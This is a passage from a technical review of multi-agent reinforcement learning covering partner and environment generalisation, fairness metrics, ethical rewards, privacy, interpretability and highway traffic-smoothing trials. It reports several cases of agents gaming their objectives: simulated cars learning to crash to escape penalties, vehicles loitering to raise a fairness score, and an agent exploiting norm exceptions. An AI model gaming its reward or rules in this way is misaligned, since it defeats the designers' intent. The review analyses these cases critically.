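Agents that have learned to work with many partners can still fail when the layout of their environment changes slightly. Jha and colleagues trained agents with Fictitious Co-Play and a newer method, E3T, on single layouts of the cooking game Overcooked. Agents trained with either method scored zero on 100 newly generated layouts. The researchers suggest that the agents had learned sequences such as "move to the third cell from the left" rather than the general task of cooking and delivering soup.

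Cross-Environment Cooperation trains an agent by self-play but changes the layout each episode. The agent learns to coordinate with new partners without practising with a varied set of them. In Dual Destination, it earned a normalised reward of 0.931 with new partners on a layout kept out of training, close to the 0.955 that a perfect partner would earn. A convention tied to particular squares helps little when the squares keep moving, so the agent has more incentive to respond to its partner.

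Jha and colleagues then recruited 80 people to play on two standard layouts. The Cross-Environment agent had not trained on those layouts, unlike the Fictitious Co-Play and E3T agents. It scored higher than Fictitious Co-Play but lower than E3T. People still rated it the least frustrating partner and the best at adapting, and it collided with them least often. Jha and colleagues suggest that its tendency to adapt may have lowered its score when people played badly.

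The evidence that environment variety beats partner variety is mixed. Across the five standard layouts, Jha and colleagues found that their method had higher cross-play scores than Fictitious Co-Play, but Kang and colleagues found the opposite on three of four:

| Layout | Fictitious Co-Play | Cross-Environment Cooperation | State blocking (Kang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter Circuit | 107 | 52 | 168 |
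| Coordination Ring | 166 | 175 | 316 |
| Cramped Room | 227 | 219 | 256 |
| Forced Coordination | 140 | 81 | 160 |

Kang and colleagues tuned their own method separately for each environment, which may explain part of its lead. The method does not need access to the layout generator, so it is easier to use where engineers cannot freely rebuild the environment.

Varying the environment resembles domain randomisation, a method for transferring policies from simulation to physical machines. At the start of each episode, the simulator draws new values for properties such as friction, mass or camera angle. The policy does not receive these values, so it has to work across the whole range, and the designer hopes that the real machine will behave like one more variation. The designer must choose the range, as with an uncertainty set, but training usually maximises average performance over the range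 instead of worst-case performance. Hu, Lerer and colleagues describe Other-Play as a form of domain randomisation that randomises how each agent labels the game. For a team of robots, a designer could vary both the physics and the partners.

### New partners in new kitchens

A household robot would have to cope with an unfamiliar person and an unfamiliar home at once. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, trained agents for this combination. According to them, Jha and colleagues had tried to combine the two kinds of variety with standard models but did not get good performance. Their method, Cross-Environment Co-Play, has two stages:

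1. Several agents train separately by self-play, each across many generated environments. The population includes copies from early, middle and late in their training.
2. A new agent trains with partners drawn from this fixed population, again across many generated environments.

The new agent also learns to predict the next state. In a kitchen, the next state depends partly on what the partner does, so predicting it well requires some model of the partner. When the researchers removed this prediction task, cross-play scores clearly fell.

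The first test of the method was a foraging task in which two agents earn a reward only when both reach the same one of two goals and stay there. All the methods did well with familiar partners and familiar goal locations. Self-play and Fictitious Co-Play failed when the goals moved. Cross-Environment Cooperation did well with new locations but worse with new partners, because varied environments alone had not stopped its agents from forming private conventions. When both the partners and the locations were new, it scored about half as much as Cross-Environment Co-Play.

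Zhang and colleagues tested methods on the five standard Overcooked layouts and 100 generated ones. Cross-Environment Co-Play and Cross-Environment Cooperation trained on none of these 105 layouts. The other methods, including Fictitious Co-Play and three newer methods that train with populations or try to identify the partner, trained separately on each standard layout. Cross-Environment Co-Play still had the highest average cross-play score on the standard layouts. On the generated layouts, it again beat Cross-Environment Cooperation, and the methods trained on single layouts failed.

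The researchers then recruited 73 people online, aged 19 to 72. Each played on one of two standard layouts, Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring, with agents trained by six methods, in random order. Cross-Environment Co-Play scored significantly higher than the other five. After each game, participants rated statements such as "The agent adapted to me when making decisions" from 1 to 5. They rated Cross-Environment Co-Play as more adaptable than the other methods, less frustrating and less likely to get in their way.

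The agent's behaviour fits what people reported. In one situation on Coordination Ring, the upper pot already holds two onions and the nearer pot, on the right, holds one. With a well-trained partner, the agent tends to put its onion in the nearer pot and leave its partner to help fill it. With a less trained partner, it more often goes to the upper pot, so that at least one soup starts cooking. The researchers could also estimate a partner's skill from the agent's internal activity. For human partners, this estimate loosely matched their self-reported Overcooked experience.

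The human study is strong evidence that the method works with new people, and four of the five competing methods had the advantage of training on the test layouts. It is weaker evidence about new places, because people played on only two layouts, neither of them among the 100 generated ones. The generated kitchens are also fairly similar to one another, because Jha and colleagues' generator takes its wall patterns from the five standard layouts and then moves the pots, ingredients and delivery points. The agents had therefore seen the standard layouts' wall patterns in training, though not the exact layouts.

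Cross-Environment Co-Play also used about seven times as many training steps in total as one Cross-Environment Cooperation agent, because at least six partners and the final agent each trained for 3 billion steps. Some of its lead may come from this extra experience. The lead probably does not come from an unusually varied population, because on the standard layouts, Zhang and colleagues' measure of how differently the partners behave was 0.299 for their population, 0.309 for Fictitious Co-Play and 0.429 for the most varied rival.

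### Policies written by language models

The best current results on several of these benchmarks come from large language models that write the policy as a program. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, gave each model the rules of a game, two hours and a way to test its programs. The model could test a program only with copies of itself, but was told to write one that would work with unfamiliar partners. The finished program then played without help from the model.

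Overcooked V2 is a harder successor to Overcooked, and some of its layouts require partners to form a convention during play. When programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 were paired with programs from separate runs, their average scores on the six layouts ranged from 130 to 218, compared with 6 to 112 for the best earlier method on each layout. In Hanabi, the researchers also tested programs with bots trained on records of human games and with the Will-Hanabi bot, which follows a set of conventions used by human players.

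| Method | With itself | With other runs | With bots trained on human games | With the Will-Hanabi bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| Self-play with more randomness | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-Belief Learning | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, given the conventions | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
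| Hybrid | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

(Off-Belief Learning limits what agents can read into each other's past actions.)

Cross-play between training runs can be a misleading test of how well an agent plays with outside partners. Self-play with more randomness scored almost the same with partners from other runs as with its own, but scored 4.41 with the Will-Hanabi bot. Fable scored more than 5 points higher with that bot when given a written description of the bot's conventions, but slightly lower with the bots trained on human games. The hybrid method trains a neural network by self-play and rewards it for matching the moves of a program, in this case one written by GPT-6 Astra. It had the highest scores with both the Will-Hanabi bot and the bots trained on human games.

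Separate runs of one language model are less independent than separate runs of ordinary reinforcement learning, because they start with the same knowledge. Programs by different models also worked well together, but those models may have learned from similar text. Memorised solutions are unlikely to fully explain these results. When the researchers asked GPT-6 Astra to list the six Overcooked V2 layouts, it got none right, but its programs beat every earlier method on all of them. Programs by several models also did well on two layouts that the researchers had designed themselves.

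### Partners with different interests

In Hanabi and Overcooked, all players want the same thing. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced Melting Pot, a set of tests for 2 to 16 players that also includes competition and mixed motives. Agents can train freely in a physical environment, called a substrate. The test then adds a background population of agents they have never met. In Clean Up, for example, players earn rewards by picking berries, but the berries stop growing unless someone cleans the river. An agent that learned to leave the cleaning to others may do well among partners who clean and badly among partners like itself.

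Some tests place a few newcomers among many background agents, to see whether they can fit in with existing norms. Others place a few background agents among many newcomers. A third kind fills the game with copies of one policy, to see what happens when everyone behaves the same way. In the first results, training agents to maximise the group's total reward often made them less robust to new social situations than training each to maximise its own reward.

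The suite has grown from more than 80 test scenarios to more than 250. Twenty-three teams took part in a contest that used 51 held-out scenarios. Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, found that its top entries were more likely to score well where cooperation was not needed. Some lower-scoring entries had stronger cooperative abilities, and the winner used hand-written rules tailored to particular environments. A high average on held-out scenarios can therefore be a poor measure of cooperation if many of them don't require it. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) extends this kind of test to language-model agents that interact in ordinary language.

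### What the scores leave out

Most of this research uses two players. The four-destination task and Melting Pot are exceptions, and Chirra and colleagues also tested their programs in Hanabi with three to five players. Larger groups matter because the number of possible conventions can grow quickly, and because an agent may have to work with several strangers who don't know one another either.

Tests with unfamiliar partners usually measure the shared reward, which can hide a loss of safety. For example, when one of the two robots is paired with a newcomer that always takes the fast lane, the pair goes well over its cost limit, but the expected reward rises from 3.09 to 3.41. A test that recorded only reward would count this pairing as a success.

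A few studies count collisions. Jha and colleagues found that Cross-Environment Cooperation had the fewest when playing with people, though an agent that stays out of the way and does less work would also collide less. Kang and colleagues accounted for this by measuring collisions per delivery in a study with 40 participants, and their method had the lowest rate. Neither study set a limit that the agents had to respect, and a collision in Overcooked only delays the cooks. Chirra and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence of safe or effective coordination with people in real settings. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* takes a more direct approach, since Seldonian methods aim to limit the probability that a learned policy breaks a condition chosen in advance.

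Measures of fairness are even rarer. Leibo and colleagues proposed checking whether newcomers reduce the background players' rewards, and whether any benefit or harm is spread evenly among those players. But the Melting Pot contest scored entries only by the newcomers' average reward, so in a game with conflicting interests, an entry could improve its score by taking more from the background players.

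## Experiments on fairness, norms, privacy and transparency

Researchers must choose a measure before they can test fairness, privacy or transparency. An experiment can then show whether a team conforms to that measure, but not whether the measure is the right one. This is a serious limitation because reasonable measures often give conflicting results.

### Four ways to share deliveries

Suppose three robots each deliver to one street, and the team must commit to one of four joint policies. The table gives the parcels each street receives per hour.

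| Policy | Street 1 | Street 2 | Street 3 | Total | Jain's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 9 | 1 | 22 | 0.71 |
| B | 11 | 6 | 3 | 20 | 0.80 |
| C | 7 | 6 | 5 | 18 | 0.98 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 1.00 |

A designer who wants only equal rewards picks D, even though every street gets more under C. Inequity aversion, a common method, pushes agents towards equality by lowering their rewards when these differ from their teammates'. Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026), in *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that such penalties often depend on past rewards. The agents then no longer play an ordinary Markov game, where rewards depend only on the current state and actions.

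A welfare function instead gives extra weight to those who have least. The α-fair function, which comes from research on sharing network capacity, is

U(x) = x¹⁻ᵅ / (1 − α), or ln x when α = 1

The team maximises the sum of U over the three streets. With α = 0 this is the total, so the team picks A. With α = 1/2 it picks B, which scores 15.00, against 14.93 for A and 14.66 for C. With α = 1 it in effect maximises the product of the three numbers and picks C, whose product is 210, against 198 for B. As α grows further, only the worst-off street matters, and the team still picks C. It does not pick D at any value of α.

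The designer can also treat fairness as a constraint and maximise the total subject to a floor on Jain's index. With a floor of 0.8, the answer is B. But if the designer tries to enforce that floor by adding λ times the index to the team's reward, the team never chooses B. It does best with A when λ is below about 15, with C when λ is between 15 and 330, and with D above that. This is the same kind of duality gap as in the two-lane game.

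### The cost of fairness in navigation

Aloor, Nayak and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperation and Fairness in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained three simulated vehicles to reach three goals, one each. They measured fairness as the average distance the vehicles travelled divided by the standard deviation of those distances. A score of F on this measure corresponds to a Jain index of F²/(1 + F²).

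During training, software assigned a goal to each vehicle in order to calculate its reward. For one team it minimised the total distance. For another it minimised the longest distance any vehicle had to travel, and the vehicles also earned a reward for keeping the fairness score high. After training, the vehicles chose their own goals. Across teams of 3 to 10 vehicles, the second team was on average 21% fairer and travelled 7% further. These averages hide a clear trend:

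| Vehicles | Fairness, efficient team | Fairness, fair team | Extra distance for the fair team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.86 | 2.09 | −1% |
| 5 | 1.36 | 1.71 | 2% |
| 7 | 1.16 | 1.40 | 10% |
| 10 | 1.05 | 1.30 | 16% |

With three vehicles, fairness improved without any loss of performance, but the improvement was small (Jain's index rose from about 0.78 to 0.81). With ten, the index rose from about 0.52 to 0.63, but the loss of performance was much larger. The space stayed the same size, so larger teams were also more crowded.

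Some of the extra distance did not improve fairness. A team of ten trained with the fair assignments but without the fairness reward had the same fairness score of 1.30 and travelled 9% less. Aloor and colleagues observed that vehicles in crowded spaces sometimes loitered to even out the distances. A vehicle with a short trip can raise the fairness score by driving in circles, with no benefit to any vehicle. The score also doesn't measure whether the vehicles reach their goals. In one illustrated episode, a team trained with random goals had the highest fairness score, although one of its three vehicles never reached a goal.

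### Fairness as a constraint in a simulated hospital

*AdaFair-MARL* (Ekpo, Liur and colleagues, 2025) sets a minimum level of fairness instead of adding a fixed reward for it. The minimum applies to Jain's index for the number of tasks each agent has completed, and a Lagrange multiplier adjusts the weight on fairness during training. Three agents with different skills carry out a simulated resuscitation, in which they place a board under the patient, do chest compressions, fetch a breathing mask and give rescue breaths. All the teams learned with QMIX, and the results are averages over five training runs.

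| Method | Full task completed | Jain's index for workload | Episodes that met the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness term | 83% | 0.33 | – |
| Fixed weight of 10 | 87% | 0.43 | – |
| Fixed weight of 30 | 90% | 0.47 | – |
| Floor of 0.55 | 93% | 0.60 | 100% |
| Floor of 0.65 | 90% | 0.64 | 100% |
| Floor of 0.75 | 90% | 0.67 | 99% |
| Floor of 0.85 | 86% | 0.93 | 99% |

Fairness did not appear to reduce performance here, since every fairer team completed the task more often than the ordinary one. The ordinary team's index of 0.33 is the lowest possible for three agents, so one agent must have done nearly all the work. Because each step of the procedure has to wait for the one before, sharing that agent's work may well speed up the task.

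However, some of these figures are inconsistent. If 99% of episodes have an index of at least 0.75, the average cannot be below about 0.746, but Ekpo and colleagues report 0.67. The row for the 0.65 floor has a similar problem. With the strictest floor, the weight on fairness reached its cap of 20 in every run, which normally means that the training constraint was still being violated. This is probably because the constraint also counts the early steps of an episode. When one agent has completed the first task and the others have completed none, the index is 1/3, however fairly the team behaves afterwards.

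It is also unclear why the adaptive method did better than a fixed weight. Its weight averaged between 3.6 and 7.4 with the three lower floors, yet these teams were fairer than the team with a fixed weight of 30, so the size of the weight cannot explain the improvement.

### Learning with a welfare function

Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues added the α-fair function to HAPPO and the closely related HATRPO. For each possible change in behaviour, the algorithm estimates how much every agent would gain, then divides each agent's gain by that agent's expected return raised to the power α. With α = 1, a gain for an agent with an expected return of 2 counts five times as much as an equal gain for one with an expected return of 10, and with α = 2 it counts 25 times as much.

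The researchers proved that the team's welfare never falls from one update to the next, and that any joint policy the agents settle on is a Nash equilibrium. The proof assumes positive rewards, finite numbers of states and actions, exact calculations and agents that see the full state.

They tested the method in Clean Up and in Harvest, where apples grow back only if the agents leave enough of them. A higher α generally made rewards more equal, and in Harvest, agents trained with the fair methods also seemed to collect slightly more apples than those trained without fairness. In Clean Up, an existing fair method without the theoretical guarantee seemed to do better than the new ones. The bands around the learning curves show variation within a stretch of training, not between separate runs, so small differences between methods may be due to chance. With α = 1.5, training sometimes became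 unstable because the updates depended heavily on whichever agent was learning worst.

The method measures fairness in expected returns, so a team that gave everything to one randomly chosen agent in each episode would count as perfectly fair.

### Fairness to whom?

All three experiments measure fairness among the agents. Unequal work matters mainly because of wear and delays if the agents are machines, but it matters more if they represent people. Ekpo and colleagues cite hospital studies in which uneven workloads raised the mental and time demands on staff by 25% to 40% and delayed critical actions.

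Fairness to the agents can conflict with fairness to the people they serve. In the delivery example, street 3 is worst off under policy A because it gets only one parcel. But if the numbers represent the robots' workloads, robot 1 is worst off because it carries twelve. A rule that protects the hardest-worked robot picks D, which gives every street less than C. Jain's index is the same in both cases, so the designer can't use it to decide whose interests to protect.

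La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Using Protected Attributes to Consider Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems*, approach the question through groups, as equality law does. They define a protected attribute as one that should not lower an agent's expected reward. Their example is a city where some cars have human drivers and others are driven by AI, which plans routes better and coordinates with other AI cars. Being driven by a human is the protected attribute. They adapt three definitions from research on bias in machine learning:

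- Demographic parity: agents with and without the attribute expect the same reward if they are otherwise alike.
- Conditional statistical parity: the same holds among agents that share a legitimate reason for earning more or less, such as a car's top speed.
- Counterfactual fairness: an agent's expected reward would be the same if only its protected attribute were different.

The 2024 paper only defines these measures. As Ekpo and colleagues note, the same researchers later built a penalty based on demographic parity into a standard learning algorithm. Two of the 2024 formulas need correcting. The counterfactual formula changes the label "human-driven" but keeps every car's driving policy and the rules of the environment. Neither depends on the label, so expected rewards never change and every system passes. The formula for the size of a parity gap adds positive and negative differences,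 so they can cancel out. If one human driver gets 5 less than a comparable AI car and another gets 5 more, the measured gap is zero.

### Ethical rewards

Designers may also want agents to follow ethical rules, such as stopping to help someone who has fallen. One approach is to add a separate ethical reward to the task reward, with a weight w. If w is too small, the agent will break a rule when doing so earns more total reward. Ethical embedding is a method of choosing w so that every optimal policy is also as ethical as possible.

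Suppose a delivery robot has three possible policies:

| Policy | Task reward | Ethical reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never stops to help | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Stops when convenient | 9 | 3 | 9 + 3w |
| Always stops | 6 | 4 | 6 + 4w |

With w = 1, the robot stops only when convenient. When w is above 3, always stopping is the only optimal policy. At exactly 3, the two policies tie, so an optimal robot might still choose the less ethical one. A much larger w would also work in theory, but the robot might learn its job slowly because the task reward would be so small by comparison. The guarantee covers only optimal policies, so a robot that is still learning may behave differently.

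In a team, even a very large weight w on the ethical reward may not be enough to make robots help. Suppose helping takes two robots, and each earns the ethical reward of 4 only if both stop. Both stopping is a Nash equilibrium when w is above 1. But both driving past is also an equilibrium, whatever the weight, because a robot that stops alone loses 4 in task reward and gains nothing. Robots that learn separately could settle on either equilibrium. The designer could solve this by rewarding each robot for stopping, whether or not the other does.

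### Obligations as constraints

Designers can also keep the rule separate from the reward. In *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Makarova and Abbas (2025) write obligations in deontic logic, the formal logic of duties and permissions. An obligation might be to reach a goal without first entering a hazard, with probability at least 0.85. Their algorithm starts with a policy that meets the obligation and changes it one state at a time, picking the action with the highest expected reward among those that keep the probability high enough.

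They prove that the algorithm stops at a policy that no single change can improve, which may not be the best policy overall. In a grid with six states, at most 42 of 100 runs found the best policy that met the 0.85 obligation, even when the algorithm sometimes tried random actions to avoid getting stuck. The example was small enough for the researchers to find the best policy by checking every possibility.

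The algorithm as published can also break the obligation it is meant to enforce. Suppose a robot has to return to its dock but earns a small reward for each step it waits. Its current policy is to go straight to the dock. To check whether waiting is allowed, the algorithm calculates the chance of returning if the robot waits once and then follows its current policy. That chance is 1, so waiting is allowed, and because waiting earns more, the new policy is to wait at every step. The robot then never returns. The proof does not account for this case. Checking the whole new policy before adopting it would solve the problem.

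The method is for one agent and treats all others as part of the environment, so it also runs into the moving target problem. Suppose robot 1 has an obligation to avoid sharing the fast lane with probability at least 0.85. If robot 2 takes that lane 10% of the time, robot 1 can always take it and still meet the obligation. If robot 2 then learns to take it 60% of the time, robot 1 breaks the obligation even though its own behaviour hasn't changed.

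Some norms also have exceptions. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, proposes a learning agent supervised by advisors that represent different stakeholders, such as the user, the police and the manufacturer. The advisors argue for and against applying a norm in the current situation, and a reasoning program decides which arguments prevail. This leaves a record of why a norm did or did not apply. But exceptions also allow what Alcaraz calls norm avoidance, in which an agent games its norms. For example, a robot that may use the cycle lane only when the pavement is blocked could learn to block the pavement.

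### Can a reward make an agent moral?

Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, ask when it makes sense to call a reward-driven agent's behaviour moral. They draw on metanormative theory, the branch of philosophy that studies what concepts such as "right", "good" and "reason" have in common across morality, law and self-interest. They argue that calling a policy moral requires a moral standard to judge it by. In reinforcement learning, the natural standard is a separate moral reward, and the most moral policy is the one that maximises it.

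Some well-known systems have no principled standard for judging whether behaviour is moral. In an experiment by Noothigattu and colleagues, an agent learned from demonstrations to play Pac-Man without eating ghosts. The reward it inferred penalised eating ghosts but also included the ordinary aims of the game. According to Knoks and Slavkovik, this mixture represents neither morality nor self-interest, so there is no principled basis for calling the resulting behaviour moral.

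They also object to treating moral reasons as numbers that one can always add up. People usually have several different reasons for and against an action, and the importance of each depends on the situation. Saving a drowning child matters more than keeping a promise to meet a friend for dinner, but in other situations a promise might matter more than someone's welfare. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues come closer to this view by using a separate reward for each value, but they rank the values in a fixed order. They also count the agent's own achievement as an ethical value. If achievement ranks above any of the others, the agent will sometimes put its task before morality.

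A reward can depend on the state, so designers could make the penalty for breaking a promise small when a child is drowning and large otherwise. This answers the point about changing importance, but the designers then have to work out the right answer for each kind of situation in advance, and there is still no better justification for the agent's choice than that it maximised the reward.

A standard for trustworthy systems does better to claim that agents comply with stated norms than to claim that they are moral. Knoks and Slavkovik note that researchers on normative multi-agent systems usually begin with a set of norms that they stipulate to be moral, so they have a clear criterion for calling behaviour moral. As with a building code, engineers can check compliance, and the people who wrote the norms have to defend them. Knoks and Slavkovik doubt that this captures what philosophers mean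 by morality, but a standard may not need to. It does need someone to be responsible for the list of norms, and a way to revise the list when compliant agents do something terrible.

### Privacy

Agents can reveal private information through the data they pool for training, the messages they send and the policies they learn. The simplest protection is to share less. Aloor and colleagues limited what each vehicle could observe, partly for privacy. They found that vehicles with no information about the goals wandered without reaching them, while those that knew only the nearest goal tended to loiter there even if another vehicle had taken it. Vehicles did much better when they knew the two nearest goals and whether each was taken. But limits like these don't show how much an observer could still work out.

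Differential privacy sets a limit on that. A procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data, and any set of outputs O,

P(M(D) is in O) ≤ eᵉ × P(M(D′) is in O), where the exponent is ε

A smaller ε means stronger privacy. The procedure achieves it by adding randomness, which makes its output less useful.

The loss in reward from privacy can be calculated for the two robots. Suppose robot 2 takes the fast lane when its customer has ordered urgent medicine, which happens half the time, and tells robot 1 in advance which lane it will use. If robot 1 always chooses the same lane as robot 2, the pair earns 3.5 on average. To protect the customer's privacy, robot 2 now names the wrong lane a quarter of the time. Each message is then at most three times as likely for one kind of order as for the other, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1. Robot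 1 still does best to follow the message, but the average reward falls to 3.125. Without messages, it would be 3, so this level of privacy removes three quarters of the benefit of communicating. If robot 2 named the wrong lane only one time in ten, the pair would earn 3.35, but privacy would be weaker, with an ε of about 2.2.

Privacy also weakens each time the same data is used. If robot 2 sends three separate noisy messages about the same order, the combined messages can be 27 times as likely for one kind of order as for the other. Learning algorithms use the same data many times, so they have to add more noise or accept a larger ε. In a team, actions can also reveal what the messages hide. For example, anyone who sees robot 2 in the fast lane knows that the order was urgent.

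Encrypted learning lets agents calculate a joint result without showing one another their inputs. Suppose three robots hold the numbers 4, 7 and 1, which might be suggested changes to a shared policy, and want to add them. Each robot splits its number into three random shares that add up to it, keeping only the last two digits of the sum. It keeps one share and sends one to each teammate.

| | Robot 1 holds | Robot 2 holds | Robot 3 holds |
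|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of 4 | 31 | 58 | 15 |
| Shares of 7 | 62 | 9 | 36 |
| Shares of 1 | 44 | 80 | 77 |
| Sum, last two digits | 37 | 47 | 28 |

The robots announce only their sums. These add up to 112, and the last two digits give the correct total of 12. No robot has seen another's number. The result is exact, so the team learns as well as it would without encryption, but the robots have to send more messages. Three robots send 6 shares per calculation, while a hundred would send 9,900. Homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted numbers, needs less coordination but much more computing.

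Neither technique prevents robots from inferring information from the total. If robots 1 and 2 share their numbers, they can subtract them from the total to recover robot 3's. Encryption during training also doesn't stop someone from studying the finished policy, so a team may need differential privacy as well.

### Decision trees

A neural network's policy consists of thousands or millions of numbers, which nobody can read as a set of reasons. One way to make the policy more transparent is to train a decision tree to imitate it. A decision tree is a series of simple questions that leads to an action, such as "Is the next robot less than two metres away?"

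The usual procedure runs the trained network, records its action in each situation and fits a small tree to these examples. The tree then controls the agent for a while. Its mistakes lead to situations that the network rarely encountered, so the procedure computes the network's action in each of them, adds these to the examples and fits a new tree. It can also give more weight to situations in which a wrong action would have serious consequences.

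The larger the team, the less often every agent's tree matches its network. If each tree matches 90% of the time and the errors are independent, two trees both match 81% of the time, and ten trees all match 35% of the time. If the two robots use a shared coin to choose the same lane, and each tree picks the wrong lane one time in ten, their average reward falls from 3.5 to 3.23. Fitting the trees jointly can help, because each tree can then learn to allow for its teammates' likely errors.

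The decision trees describe exactly what each agent will do if the operator deploys them in place of the networks. If the operator keeps the networks and uses the trees to explain them, the explanation is wrong wherever the two differ, which may include the rare situations that matter most. Larger trees are more accurate but harder to read. A tree with five levels of questions has at most 32 endpoints, while one with 15 levels can have 32,768. Even when the trees are small, a person could read every one and still not foresee what the agents would do together, because ten trees with 32 endpoints each have about 10¹⁵ combinations of endpoints.

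A tree also can't show why the agents adopted a convention. In Dual Destination, for example, the red agent's tree might just output "go up". Red goes up because blue happened to go down more often early in training, but neither tree includes that history.

### Shapley values

Shapley values, from cooperative game theory, divide a team's result among its members. An agent's Shapley value is how much it adds to the result when it joins the team, averaged over all possible orders in which the agents could join one at a time.

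Suppose robot 1 carries parcels through a gate that either robot 2 or robot 3 can hold open. The team earns 12 if robot 1 and at least one of the others are present, and nothing otherwise. In two of the six orders in which the robots can join, robot 1 joins first and the next robot adds 12. In the other four, robot 1 adds 12 when it joins. Averaging over the six orders gives Shapley values of 8 for robot 1 and 2 for each of the others, which add up to the team's 12.

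These values don't predict what would happen if the operator removed a robot. Without robot 2, the team would still earn 12, because robot 3 would hold the gate. The values also depend on how the simulator represents an absent agent, which might stand still, act at random or follow some average policy. The remaining agents may never have trained without that teammate, so their behaviour may be a poor measure of how much they need it. With 20 agents there are about a million subsets of the team, so researchers usually estimate the values from a sample of subsets.

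Shapley values also do not settle who is to blame when something goes wrong. If both robots take the fast lane and incur a safety cost of 1, and "absent" means staying in the slow lane, each has a Shapley value of 1/2. The values would be the same if robot 2 had been obliged to give way, because they measure only how much each robot's presence contributed to the cost.

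## Evidence from physical and deployed systems

Field evidence is hard to interpret in large part because researchers can't run the same rush hour on a real road both with and without a new controller, as they can in a simulator. Two projects on Interstate 24, an American highway near Nashville, show this difficulty.

### One hundred cars in morning traffic

In dense traffic, one driver braking slightly too hard can make the next brake harder, starting a stop-and-go wave that travels backwards along the road and wastes fuel. In November 2022 the CIRCLES project, a consortium led by American universities, sent about 100 automated cars into the morning traffic to damp these waves. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles*, describe a system with two layers. A central "speed planner" calculated target speeds for each stretch of road, using reports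 from the cars and commercial traffic data that was about three minutes old. A controller in each car then determined how to use the target.

In most of the cars (97 were Nissan Rogues), this controller was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. It changed two settings of the car's ordinary adaptive cruise control, the maximum speed and the gap to the car ahead, but did not steer or work the pedals.

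Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*, put a large fleet on the road but used single-agent training. They trained one automated car in simulation, where it drove behind a vehicle that replayed a recorded highway journey, and 24 simulated human drivers followed it. The cars on the road exchanged data with the server but not with one another. Because only one car was learning, the moving target problem never arose in training, so the experiment cannot show whether methods designed for that problem work on a highway.

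The project ran into badly defined rewards. An early version penalised fuel use and hard acceleration, and the simulated cars learned to crash because crashing ended the penalties. A second version added a penalty for gaps that were too small or too large, but the crashes continued. They stopped when Jang and colleagues counted the fuel used by the whole line of vehicles and made the agent plan further ahead. That solved the problem for this controller, but safety still depended on the balance between several terms in one reward. A separate limit on collisions would have made the safety requirement explicit.

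On the road, the network operated with several safeguards. A trained driver was at the wheel, and the manufacturer's cruise control still handled the following distance. Software also kept the network's speed setting between 15 mph below and 5 mph above the car's average speed over the last second, and always between 20 and 73 mph. These limits work somewhat like a shield, but without a proof that the permitted actions are safe.

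An earlier controller set the acceleration directly and needed a stronger safeguard. In *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024) made it brake as hard as permitted whenever the estimated time to a collision fell to six seconds. The estimate uses a speed slightly above the car's actual speed, so two cars travelling at 30 metres per second must stay at least 30 metres apart.

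The test week's log is some of the most useful evidence on robustness. On Monday, engineers found that the speed setting could default to 59 mph when a car was stopped. On Wednesday, the speed planner's server was offline for about ten minutes, and the software misclassified some eastbound positions as westbound. On Thursday, the server responded slowly or not at all because its queries had become too demanding. The engineers fixed these faults during the week, and the log lists no faults for Friday. A designer who chose an uncertainty set in advance might well have included noisy speed readings but left out a server that stops responding.

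### Did the waves get smaller?

A network of 276 cameras along 4.2 miles of the highway recorded about 600,000 vehicle trajectories each morning. But Jang and colleagues had no good baseline, because the weather was bad on Tuesday, the only day without automated cars. They therefore compared vehicles on the same mornings by their distance from the nearest active automated car ahead.

Vehicles close behind an automated car had less variable speeds and used less fuel per unit of time. In slower traffic on Friday, a measure of the spread in speeds and accelerations was 10.23 for vehicles up to 300 metres behind and 14.40 for those 300 to 600 metres behind. These results are consistent with the automated cars damping traffic waves, though Jang and colleagues present them as preliminary.

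The fuel result is harder to interpret because vehicles close behind the automated cars also drove more slowly. If a car uses 10% less fuel per second but travels 10% more slowly, it burns the same amount per mile. The slower speed also delayed the people following, who had not agreed to take part.

Lee and colleagues describe a traffic wave on Wednesday that shrank as two cars with the controller on drove through it, grew as four with it off did, and shrank again behind several with it on. They call such observations anecdotal. Drivers could switch the controller off, and the cars used it 38% of the time on Wednesday, compared with 78% on Thursday. If drivers tended to switch it off in heavy traffic, cars with it off would be common in the worst waves even if the controller had no effect.

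The figures from simulation are larger and clearer. Jang and colleagues report a 9% improvement in fuel economy when 4% of vehicles used the final controller, and Lichtlé and colleagues report savings of over 15% on journeys with many waves. The field data do not confirm either number. It is also unclear how much learning contributed. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (2023) presents evidence from the same test week that a single car with a hand-designed, model-based controller could dissipate a wave. Finding out whether learning helps would require comparing the two kinds of controller in similar traffic.

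### Sixty-seven speed-limit signs

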